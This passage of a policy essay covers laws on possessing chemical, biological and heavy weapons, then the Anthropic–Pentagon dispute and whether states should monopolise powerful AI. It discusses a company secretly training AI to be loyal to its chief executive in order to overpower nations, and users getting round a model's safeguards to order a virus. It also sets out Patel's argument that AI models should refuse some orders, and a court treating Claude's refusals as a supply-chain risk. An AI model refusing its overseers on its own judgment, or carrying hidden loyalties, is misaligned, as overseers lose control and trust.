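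The United States had the opposite problem because Congress borrowed the treaty's broad definition when it made private possession of chemical weapons a crime in 1998. Under the statute, almost any chemical that can kill, disable or permanently harm a person or animal is a weapon unless its holder has a peaceful purpose.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Over several months she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

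In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Bond's chemical weapons convictions. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that nobody would ordinarily describe her conduct as chemical warfare, and that Congress hadn't clearly said it wanted federal prosecutors to take over local assault cases. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought Roberts had rewritten a law that plainly covered her conduct. Congress left the statute unchanged, so the law narrowed only through the Court's reading of it.

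Scalia was right about the text, because Bond had toxic chemicals and her purpose wasn't peaceful. But a test based only on purpose puts petty spite in the same class as mass murder, so the law also needs a minimum scale of harm. The Court set only a vague minimum, which a legislature could define more clearly.

### Plague by post

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and had links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a laboratory supplier. As Morse recounts, no law stopped him from acquiring them. The supplier told him that only an established laboratory could open an account, so he faxed false details on a fake letterhead and passed off his home address as a laboratory's. He then ordered the vials by telephone and later rang again to complain about the delay.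 His description of his planned experiments worried the staff, who told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The police found the vials, still sealed, in the glove compartment of his car.

Nobody fell ill. Possessing such bacteria for use as a weapon was already a crime, but prosecutors would have had to prove that intention, and Harris said he was researching a book. They instead prosecuted him for the lies he had told to get the account. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and got 18 months' probation and an order to stop saying he worked for the CIA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

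Congress responded in 1996 by ordering health officials to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, now known as select agents. The officials had to consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received anything on the list, but not if they only kept what they already had.

Another case involving Harris soon illustrated the problem of dual use. In February 1998 the FBI arrested him and another man near Las Vegas after a tip that they had "military-grade anthrax". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped* reports that the material turned out to be a vaccine. The Justice Department (1998) dropped the charges but accused Harris of breaking his probation.

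In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, making 22 people ill and killing five of them. Decontaminating the offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because the registration rule covered only laboratories that had transferred the agent since 1997.

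Besides the possession offence based on purpose, Congress banned certain people, including convicted felons, fugitives and people dishonourably discharged from the military, from having any select agent. In 2002 it required everyone else who held one to register, and required the Attorney General to check the people who would handle it. Morse counts more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved individuals by the end of 2012. Anyone who keeps a select agent without registering can be imprisoned for up to five years, whatever their reason.

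These rules would have stopped Harris, but probably not the person the FBI blames for the letters. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory in Maryland, sent them on his own. He was authorised to work with anthrax and had spent years on vaccines against it. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the science alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. If the FBI is right, someone with permission to handle anthrax carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history. A background check in 2001 would have shown him to be a respected government scientist. The government has since added continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous agents, which address this risk more directly.

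Honest researchers bear most of the burden of the pathogen rules. In 2003 television viewers saw Thomas Butler, a respected plague researcher in Texas, in handcuffs. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* notes that none of the 15 charges he first faced involved terrorism or a breach of the new select-agent rules. Morse describes scientists' worry that the rules could slow work on vaccines and treatments and leave the public less safe. He also asks whether a trained microbiologist could simply isolate many of the agents from nature, which is not possible with enriched uranium.

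### How lists go wrong

A list tells people in advance what they can't have. A scientist can look up whether Ebola virus is a select agent, whereas Foral had to guess whether a prosecutor would object to what he kept in his freezer. But somebody has to maintain the list, and officials tend to add to it. According to *Trimming tiers*, the select agent list began with 46 entries in 1996 and had 79 by 2008. A reform that began in 2010 cut it to 66 and set stricter rules for the most dangerous agents.

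A list can also fail because a cross-reference goes out of date. In 2004 Congress defined the possession offence by citing two numbered sections of the health department's regulations. Three months later the department moved its main list to a different section. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that this accidentally left ricin, a poison from castor beans, outside the offence for over a decade.

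Nobody seems to have noticed the gap in the statute until February 2017, when William Christopher Gibbs drove to a Georgia hospital and said that he had made ricin and got some on himself. Police found a bottle in his car that tested positive for ricin. In September 2018 a judge dismissed the charge of unregistered possession because ricin wasn't in either of the sections the statute named. Congress has since reworded the offence in the U.S. Code to refer to the whole set of regulations. The offence based on purpose never depended on the list, so it seems to have covered Gibbs all along, but prosecutors would have had to argue about what he wanted the ricin for.

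The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Sarin is in Schedule 1, for chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, and a country may have no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that factories use in bulk, and companies mostly just have to declare large amounts and accept occasional inspections.

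The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors visit, but a chemical doesn't have to be listed to be a weapon. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. He survived, but a woman who later came across the discarded poison died. Member states didn't add Novichok agents to the schedules until 2019, but the agent used in Salisbury was already a chemical weapon because it was meant to harm people.

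American law treats the smallpox virus more like an atomic bomb than like other germs. Since 2004 it has been a separate crime to possess the virus except under the authority of the health secretary, with a sentence of 25 years to life. Private laboratories cannot register to hold it. Congress justified the ban with a formal finding that private people and companies have "no legitimate reason" to hold the virus, atomic or radiological weapons, or portable anti-aircraft missiles without explicit government authorisation. This reasoning is close to Mill's test for poisons. The ban hinders medicine very little, because smallpox no longer occurs in nature and the official research stocks are held in just two places.

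Even the smallpox offence was hard to define precisely. The offence includes any derivative of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. Harmless relatives, including the virus in the smallpox vaccine, are genetically very similar, and the Justice Department (2008) had to write an opinion on what the definition covers.

Synthetic DNA makes lists harder to rely on. Companies now make genetic material to order, and in 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. Berman explains that a customer can order short pieces that are harmless separately, and that people can use AI tools to design dangerous sequences that match nothing on a list. She reports that no country yet legally requires every supplier to screen its orders. A law the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require sellers of listed sequences to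 check who the customer is and what the material is for, much as Mill's register would for poison sellers.

### Tanks, machine guns and missiles

Artillery pieces are not used to make medicine, so a law on heavy weapons can regulate them according to their design. In the United States, federal law allows private people to own a working tank, although commentators often say that it doesn't.

The U.S. Code's *Machine Guns, Destructive Devices, and Certain Other Firearms* (2023) regulates a tank's gun but has no specific rule about tanks. With exceptions for antiques and sporting weapons, anything that uses an explosive to fire a projectile through a barrel more than half an inch wide is a "destructive device". The main gun on a modern Abrams tank qualifies, with a bore of about 4.7 inches. Private people may have a destructive device if the government approves the transfer and enters it in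 a central register.

Officials at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) read the law the same way. One told the Detroit Free Press, in an article that appears in Gander Newsroom as *Is it legal to own a tank in Michigan?*, that a tank with a working gun needs registration, a tax stamp and background checks. The Daily Dot's *It is 100 percent legal to buy this fully operational tank online* describes a tank for sale for about $250,000, with a live 120-millimetre cannon and ten projectiles. Another ATF spokesman confirmed the owner could register and sell such a gun.

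In practice very few people have a working tank gun, and most collectors' tanks have disabled ones. Private collectors generally can't import a working gun, and each explosive shell needs its own approval. Jalopnik's *Owning A Military Tank Is Legal In All 50 States* says that in some states permission for the gun is impossible to get. Since May 1986 federal law has also barred private ownership of any machine gun that wasn't lawfully in private hands by then, so a collector may be able to keep a tank's cannon but not the newer machine gun mounted beside it.

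The law is stricter about portable anti-aircraft missiles. Possessing one carries a sentence of 25 years to life under another part of the U.S. Code, with exceptions only for governments and their contractors. Legislators seem to have cared about how easily somebody could hide the weapon and how many people one shot could kill, both of which fit the case for bans over lawsuits. A tank weighs up to 60 tonnes and is hard to hide, while a missile fits in the boot of a car and can bring down an airliner with hundreds of people on board. Explosive power can't explain the stricter treatment, because a tank shell can do as much damage to a building as such a missile.

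Weapons, unlike germs, also raise a constitutional problem. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Second Amendment protects a person's right to keep a handgun at home. Justice Scalia's opinion limited the right to weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes and accepted a tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual weapons". He acknowledged that citizens with small arms could hardly resist modern bombers and tanks, but said this didn't change the meaning of the right. *Heller* therefore gives little support to the argument, which Farrell took from Vinge's story, that private people need weapons strong enough to deter a state.

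Judges can apply the test easily by counting owners, but it is partly circular, as Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent. Machine guns are unusual largely because Congress taxed them heavily in 1934 and barred civilians from owning newly made ones in 1986. Without those laws, millions of people might own them, and the same test might protect them. A manufacturer could also make a new weapon common by selling it quickly, before any legislature has studied it. The number of owners surely affects how disruptive a ban would be, but it is a poor measure of whether a weapon is too dangerous to own, since more owners can mean more risk.

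Governments haven't always kept the heaviest weapons to themselves. In the eighteenth century, merchants armed their own ships with cannon, and some of these ships could fight small warships. During the War of Independence, the Continental Congress issued about 1,700 letters of marque, which authorised private ships to capture enemy vessels. Around 800 of these privateers captured or destroyed some 600 British ships. Shipowners generally didn't need permission to own the cannon, but to get a letter of marque they had to post a bond of thousands of dollars against misconduct. In 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering, though the United States never signed the agreement.

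Privateers show that private people have held weapons of war, but they are weak evidence that private people could safely hold modern ones. A ship with twenty guns was visible for miles, needed a large crew, and could be outgunned by a navy. It could ruin a harbour town over several hours, but it could not kill a city's population in a minute. Federal law still generally lets Americans own muzzle-loading cannon, according to ClearanceJobs, although local rules vary.

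### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard related materials, and control their borders and exports.

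The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation that isn't acting under the lawful authority of a state, so a contractor doesn't count as one while it assembles warheads for the American government. The resolution is the closest thing in international law to a worldwide ban on private possession, and it doesn't restrict governments' own nuclear weapons.

The Security Council used its power to bind every UN member, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. Some governments complained that fifteen countries were making law for everyone else. Their objection to the procedure was reasonable, though few wanted to defend private possession of nerve gas. *Commentary to the Draft Convention* sets out an alternative, a treaty that would make individuals criminally liable under international law for developing, possessing or using biological or chemical weapons. Governments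 haven't adopted it.

States have carried out Resolution 1540 unevenly. Nearly all have sent in at least one report, but the resolution sets no penalty for a government that does little, and it lets each state decide what an "appropriate" law is. The 1540 Committee (2011), which monitors progress for the Security Council, said after seven years that much work remained. Fifteen years later, Berman still finds that most countries have no comprehensive law on biological security. National laws on chemical weapons are more complete, because the chemical weapons treaty has its own inspectors and staff, but in the early 2020s only about three in five of its members had laws covering all the basic measures. The OPCW (2025), which runs the treaty, still reports each year on the members that lack some of these laws and plans help for them.

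Much of the current work consists of meetings and training. *1540er Issue 4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a meeting in Washington in February 2026 for countries in the Americas, and another at which Indian officials and companies compared their experience of trade controls. The next full review is due in 2027, according to the 1540 Committee's *What's New?*. Enforcing a ban costs much more than passing one, because a country has to pay people to inspect laboratories and search cargo. A poor country with no chemical industry has more urgent things to spend money on, but a single country that doesn't enforce its ban can be enough for a smuggler.

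### Which test suits dual-use things

| Test | What a prosecutor must prove | New inventions | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Peaceful uses don't justify this type or amount | Covered immediately | Bond's doorknobs, Foral's freezer |
| List | The item is on the list and the holder had no permission | Missed until officials add them | Ricin and the renumbered regulations |
| Type of weapon | The object fits the legal description | Covered if the design fits | No use for things that aren't built as weapons |

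Purpose is the best test of what to forbid when a thing has both peaceful and destructive uses. Of these tests, only purpose distinguishes chlorine used to treat water from chlorine loaded into a shell. A list of banned substances would either include chlorine and burden every waterworks in the country, or omit it and fail to cover chlorine weapons.

But purpose is a bad guide for inspectors, who can't ask everybody what their chemicals are for and may recognize a hostile purpose too late. With a list, they know where to go. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two tests, which works better than using either alone. Listed chemicals are subject to registration and inspection, and any other chemical is still forbidden if the holder can't justify having it. American law on pathogens adopted roughly the same arrangement after Harris and the anthrax letters exposed its gaps.

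The combination works less well for pathogens, because inspectors can learn so little from the quantity. A few grams of nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, while a private company has no innocent reason to hold a tonne. But a scientist developing a vaccine and a terrorist planning an attack might both start with a single vial of a pathogen. Officials then have to judge the person who holds it, and the FBI's account of Ivins suggests that a person can change after they approve him.

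## Whether the state may hold what private persons may not

If the FBI is right about the anthrax letters, the man who sent them worked for the government. American law still lets the government keep anthrax, plutonium and thousands of nuclear warheads, while a private citizen who has a warhead faces at least 25 years in prison. Supporters of this arrangement need a reason to treat the government differently, and the danger of warheads isn't enough, because a warhead is just as dangerous when the government holds it.

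### Why a state has to be the strongest party

The usual reason for letting the state hold what private persons may not comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Private persons may still use force in some cases, such as self-defence, but the state decides which. To enforce its decisions, it has to be able to overpower anyone who defies them.

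Suppose a landowner's private army could defeat the national army. If a court ordered him to pay his taxes or release a prisoner, nobody could make him obey. His neighbours would suffer most, because only his goodwill would protect them from him. A superweapon could put its owner in the same position without the expense of an army.

The argument from the monopoly on force supports a possession ban regardless of the odds of a disaster. The arguments about unpaid damage and accumulating risk are much weaker against a single owner who is extremely rich and careful, but this one still applies to him, because he would be above the law even if he never hurt anyone.

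However, the argument doesn't show that the government should own a superweapon. If nobody has one, a government can enforce its laws with police and an ordinary army. It needs one mainly because another government has a superweapon or may soon get one. So the case for a state monopoly rather than a universal ban depends heavily on foreign rivals.

The economist Noah Smith applies the argument to AI in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He says a state that a private militia could defeat would no longer be able to make laws or keep the public safe. He thinks this is why Americans may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. He is wrong about the tank, because its owner can register the gun. He admits that one nuclear bomb wouldn't defeat the American military, but says the military couldn't stop the bomb's owner from destroying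 the city of his choice.

Smith's point works best for owners who would use a weapon to bargain, and less well for those who just want to kill people, because being able to destroy a city doesn't by itself make someone able to rule it. Aum Shinrikyo killed commuters in Tokyo, and the Japanese police arrested its leader two months later. But a man with a hidden atomic bomb could threaten to use it if anyone arrested him, and the police might have to leave him alone.

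Smith says many people in the industry expect frontier AI to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons combined. He argues that if one company alone controlled such a system, its chief executive would in effect be emperor of the Earth. If several companies each had one, their chief executives would be warlords with every existing government at their mercy. He concludes that no government will let this happen, and that companies should submit to the state.

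He also worries that an ordinary customer, such as an angry teenager, could get around a model's safeguards and have an AI agent order a deadly virus from a laboratory. This danger is different because the teenager couldn't use the model to rule over others. A government could address it by licensing users or requiring better safeguards, without owning the model.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

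Smith was writing about a real dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic's Claude was for a time one of the few frontier models that the government could use for classified work. The company's contracts prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

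*Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes Amodei's answer that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough for them. Amodei objected to surveillance because the law had fallen behind. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

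The department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out the first threat by announcing that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. This would have cut the company off from the cloud providers that run its models. As Thompson notes, the law didn't seem to give Hegseth that much power, because it covers only work on government contracts. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work the same day as Hegseth's announcement.

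Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It won in California in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and the judge found that it didn't fit Anthropic.

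In September Anthropic lost its case in Washington, which concerned the second law. That law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Two of the three appeal judges held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded them. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The third judge thought that this law, like the first, required malice.

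Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, nearly any software company could be a risk if it disagreed with the Pentagon about how its product should be used.

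In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but the wider designation under the first law is void.

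The label hasn't destroyed Anthropic, which sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms also forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exceptions Amodei had described.

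OpenAI says it has limits too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which the company says its defence contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. So the Pentagon seems able to accept such limits in a contract, and the quarrel may have been more about who decides when a limit applies.

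### Whether states will seize it and whether they should

Thompson thinks the Pentagon's reaction was extreme but predictable. In January Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. As AI approaches that level of power, he thinks either Anthropic will leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

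Thompson grants that current models don't rival the military, and he says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. But he claims that states act on power, and that no state will tolerate an independent power growing inside it.

This prediction about what governments will do may well be correct, but it doesn't show that they would be right to do it. The same prediction would apply to North Korea if a company there built a superweapon, but few people would conclude that Kim Jong Un ought to have it. Smith expects the Chinese Communist Party to resist a private superintelligence just as an elected government would.

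Even as a prediction, it has exceptions, because a state may tolerate a private power for a long time if it finds the arrangement useful. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a private trading firm, had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Parliament tightened its control over the company but didn't abolish its rule in India until 1858, after a huge rebellion. Parliament was probably patient because the company's army was on the other side of the world and served British interests.

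The moral argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells weapons to the Pentagon, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Luckey adds that apparently simple limits require difficult decisions, such as what counts as an autonomous weapon or whether a ship near a hostile coast is there for defence, and he thinks elected officials should make them.

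Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, accepts part of this. Noahpinion quotes him saying that it doesn't sound right for a company to impose policy on the military, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. But two administrations had agreed to them. Ball says the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why, but the government instead tried to ruin a company for refusing to sell on its terms. He argues that private property no longer means anything if the government can do that whenever it invokes national security.

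Smith replies that property isn't the issue, because a state must keep its monopoly on force regardless of ownership law. But his argument is mostly about a future system that could overpower the United States, while Ball's is mostly about Claude as it was in early 2026. The Pentagon could replace that Claude with a competitor's product, so Anthropic's refusal to sell it didn't threaten the state's monopoly on force.

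Ball's argument is weaker if only one company has the technology and the army can't do without it. Even Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who defends Anthropic, says he would probably have refused its terms in Hegseth's place. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), he imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet in any war Musk considers unjust. No army could rely on a supplier with that power. Patel objects only to the government's attempt to punish Anthropic afterwards.

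Supporters of AI regulation have been accused of hypocrisy over the dispute. The investor Marc Andreessen said that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and has spent years calling for more oversight, says this charge is confused. He is surely right, since a person can support food inspections without wanting inspectors to be able to close any restaurant that refuses them a personal favour.

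*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, Congress should restrict what the military may do. Thompson also wants new surveillance laws. Legislation would answer Luckey's objection, because elected representatives would set the limits. But it would take time, and the government would still interpret the laws that bind it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had used an antiterrorism law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

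Spencer Ackerman's call to take AI away from oligarchs by nationalising it is a moral argument, unlike Thompson's. But if the government had owned Anthropic in February, Hegseth could have removed the limits on surveillance without a court case. A supporter of public ownership can answer that the Pentagon needn't be the owner. Congress gave the atomic monopoly to a civilian commission in 1946 largely for this reason, although the commission still made bombs for the military.

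### How a company could overpower a country

Thompson and Smith assume that an AI company could one day rival a state. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, describes how that might happen. Cotra starts by observing that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to repair security holes as fast as other AI systems find them, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every army might depend on AI to defend itself against other armies' AI.

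That dependence isn't very dangerous while several companies have similar models, as they do now. The leading American companies have been within a few months of each other. But if AI begins to do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes a huge advantage.

As an invented example, suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. If the capability of the best models doubles every four months, its model is about 1.7 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, three months contain about six and a half doublings, and its model is about 90 times as capable. There is no agreed unit for capability, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show why the same lead in time could matter much more when progress is faster.

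Cotra thinks the leading AI company could then gain power in two ways. It could secretly train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, then sell it to the police and the army. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the American military. She considers this plausible if progress is fast enough.

She doesn't propose nationalisation. One remedy would be to keep several companies level with each other, but she thinks that would be hard to arrange, and a tight race would leave them less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell the public any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a secret lead. The second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing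 this. An outside body would check that companies followed both rules.

The first rule would work badly for a model that could help people make biological weapons, because it would require the company to sell the public what a possession ban is meant to keep from them. The second wouldn't settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since Amodei's complaint was that the law allows too much surveillance. But both rules would deal with the danger of a company becoming too powerful without handing its power to the government. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, and worries that the executive branch would then choose what the models are loyal to.

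### What governments have done with their power

Governments have killed far more people than private groups have. The deadliest attack by a non-state group, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, killed roughly 1.5 to 2 million of the country's about eight million people through executions, starvation and overwork. That is equivalent to the September 11 attacks every two or three days throughout their rule. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people.

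None of these governments needed a superweapon, because they had police, records, railways and populations that couldn't fight back. Someone who fears mass killing therefore has a good reason not to give a state more power over its citizens.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to states, because private groups have rarely had the same means, and governments are part of the reason. The East India Company, an exception, kept collecting land tax in Bengal through the famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates ten million. Its shareholders were in London, and the people it taxed had no vote. This suggests the danger comes from rulers who don't answer to the people they rule, whether those rulers are officials or merchants.

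A democracy that holds superweapons can't choose which later governments will inherit them. The weapons belong to the state, so they pass to whoever wins the next election, or stay with a leader who loses it and refuses to leave. This is a problem for supporters of state monopoly who might reply that only democracies should be trusted with such weapons.

Democratic control can also be weaker than it sounds. An American president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress or the Defense Secretary. Rebecca Gibbons, despite her criticism of nuclear analogies, discusses this sole authority alongside the personal power of AI chief executives. In both cases one person may control something that affects everyone. Voters chose the president, which matters, but they have no say in the few minutes when he decides whether to launch.

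In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. This was understandable, since a nuclear deterrent doesn't work if the officers might not fire. But Hering had noticed that the system had no check on the president except the conscience of launch officers.

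### Soldiers who never refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that check. Patel expects that within twenty years AI systems will do 99% of the work of armies, police forces and government offices. He may be wrong about the date, but the worry would arise well before AI's share of the work reached that level.

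Patel gives two examples. When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, East German border guards didn't fire on the crowds. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning station, saw a warning of five American missiles, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Patel thinks the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated if he had. That is hard to know, because other officers might also have doubted the warning, but Petrov's decision removed a serious risk of retaliation.

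Mass surveillance shows how much a government's power depends on labour. Patel estimates that America has 100 million security cameras. If an AI model examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that a model processes) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the cost would be about

100 million × 3.15 million frames a year × 1,000 ÷ 1 million × $0.10 ≈ $31.5 billion a year.

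No police force could hire enough people to watch all those cameras. A government could afford to have AI do it, especially as Patel says the cost of a given level of AI performance falls tenfold each year. If that continued, the bill would be about $30 million after three years.

This is a problem for private control as well as for state monopoly. The calculation uses a cheap open-weight model, not a frontier one, and Patel expects open models to stay about a year behind the frontier. A government could therefore watch everyone even if every frontier company refused to help. Keeping the best models in private hands would delay the problem slightly, but only a law or a strong public expectation against such surveillance would solve it.

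Patel thinks a model should have moral convictions and be able to refuse some orders. He admits that this sounds like the start of a science fiction disaster, and that people will disagree about whether the same model is virtuous or disobedient. The court in Washington faced a small version of this disagreement. It treated Claude's refusals as evidence that the model was unsafe for the military, whereas Patel sees the ability to refuse as one of the few protections against a tyrant.

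Both have a point. Nobody wants an air defence system that delays during an attack by disputing its operators' orders. But if the system will also fire on a crowd when an official tells it to, the country depends entirely on that official's judgment. Human soldiers have both failings to some extent, so armies train them to obey lawful orders and refuse obviously criminal ones. Cotra's rule about obeying the law is meant to do the same for machines.

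Patel is also suspicious of licensing. He thinks Anthropic is naive to ask for a strong AI regulator, because a power-hungry government could abuse vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security". He would rather ban destructive uses, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, than give the government control over AI as a whole. This is close to Rothbard's position and has the same weakness, that a ban on use may come too late.

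His account also shows that a government doesn't need a licensing law to put pressure on a company. The written version of his essay mentions competition law, the permits that data centres need for new power stations, and the federal contracts of the firms that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Hegseth used a purchasing law. A licensing law with narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal might give a company more protection than it has now, although a badly written one would give it less.

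### A ban that binds governments too

A third group thinks no owner would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, holds that nobody can yet control a machine much cleverer than people. If so, a government that built one would lose control of it just as a company would. He wants an international ban on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) gives a rule for deciding who should make the law on a dangerous product:

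1. If the product endangers only customers who know the risks, the matter is normally between them and the company.
2. If it may kill people near the customer, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can each make their own rules.
3. If it may kill people on the other side of the planet, countries have to agree on a rule together.

He puts superintelligence in the third group because a country that banned it at home would be no safer from one in Iceland. He adds that a partial ban wouldn't reduce the harm in proportion. Stopping one coal-fired power station slightly reduces warming, but stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster slightly.

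Outside AI, the rule explains why cities can have different fireworks laws while countries negotiate about smallpox. It is also a reason not to rely on a state monopoly for anything in the third group, because people abroad can't vote on who runs the government that holds the weapon, much as American voters can't vote on whether Amodei runs his company.

Yudkowsky, once a libertarian of sorts, acknowledges that a ban, like any law, ultimately relies on people with guns. But he thinks lawful force differs from banditry because people can predict and avoid it. They know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will shoot them. The point of a working state monopoly on force is that force comes from a few sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn. He wants a ban on superintelligence to be equally predictable, so that everybody knows in advance what will happen to those who break it.

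Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning against vigilantes. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yudkowsky argued that such attacks are both wrong and useless. He reasoned that if one company disappeared, others would buy the chips it had wanted, so only a rule that applies everywhere could stop the research.

A commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than random violence, but denied that state force is always predictable and private force always random. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that it said he was breaking. Some governments also punish people unpredictably. Yudkowsky limits his claim to a well-functioning state, so the objection doesn't refute him, but his argument for lawful force is weaker wherever officials ignore the law, as the California judge thought American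 officials had done to Anthropic.

Enforcement between states is harder. Under his plan, countries would move the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He would accept such a strike even against North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, because he doubts that its leaders would start a nuclear war they were bound to lose. Many people who believe him about AI would still hesitate to risk a nuclear war.

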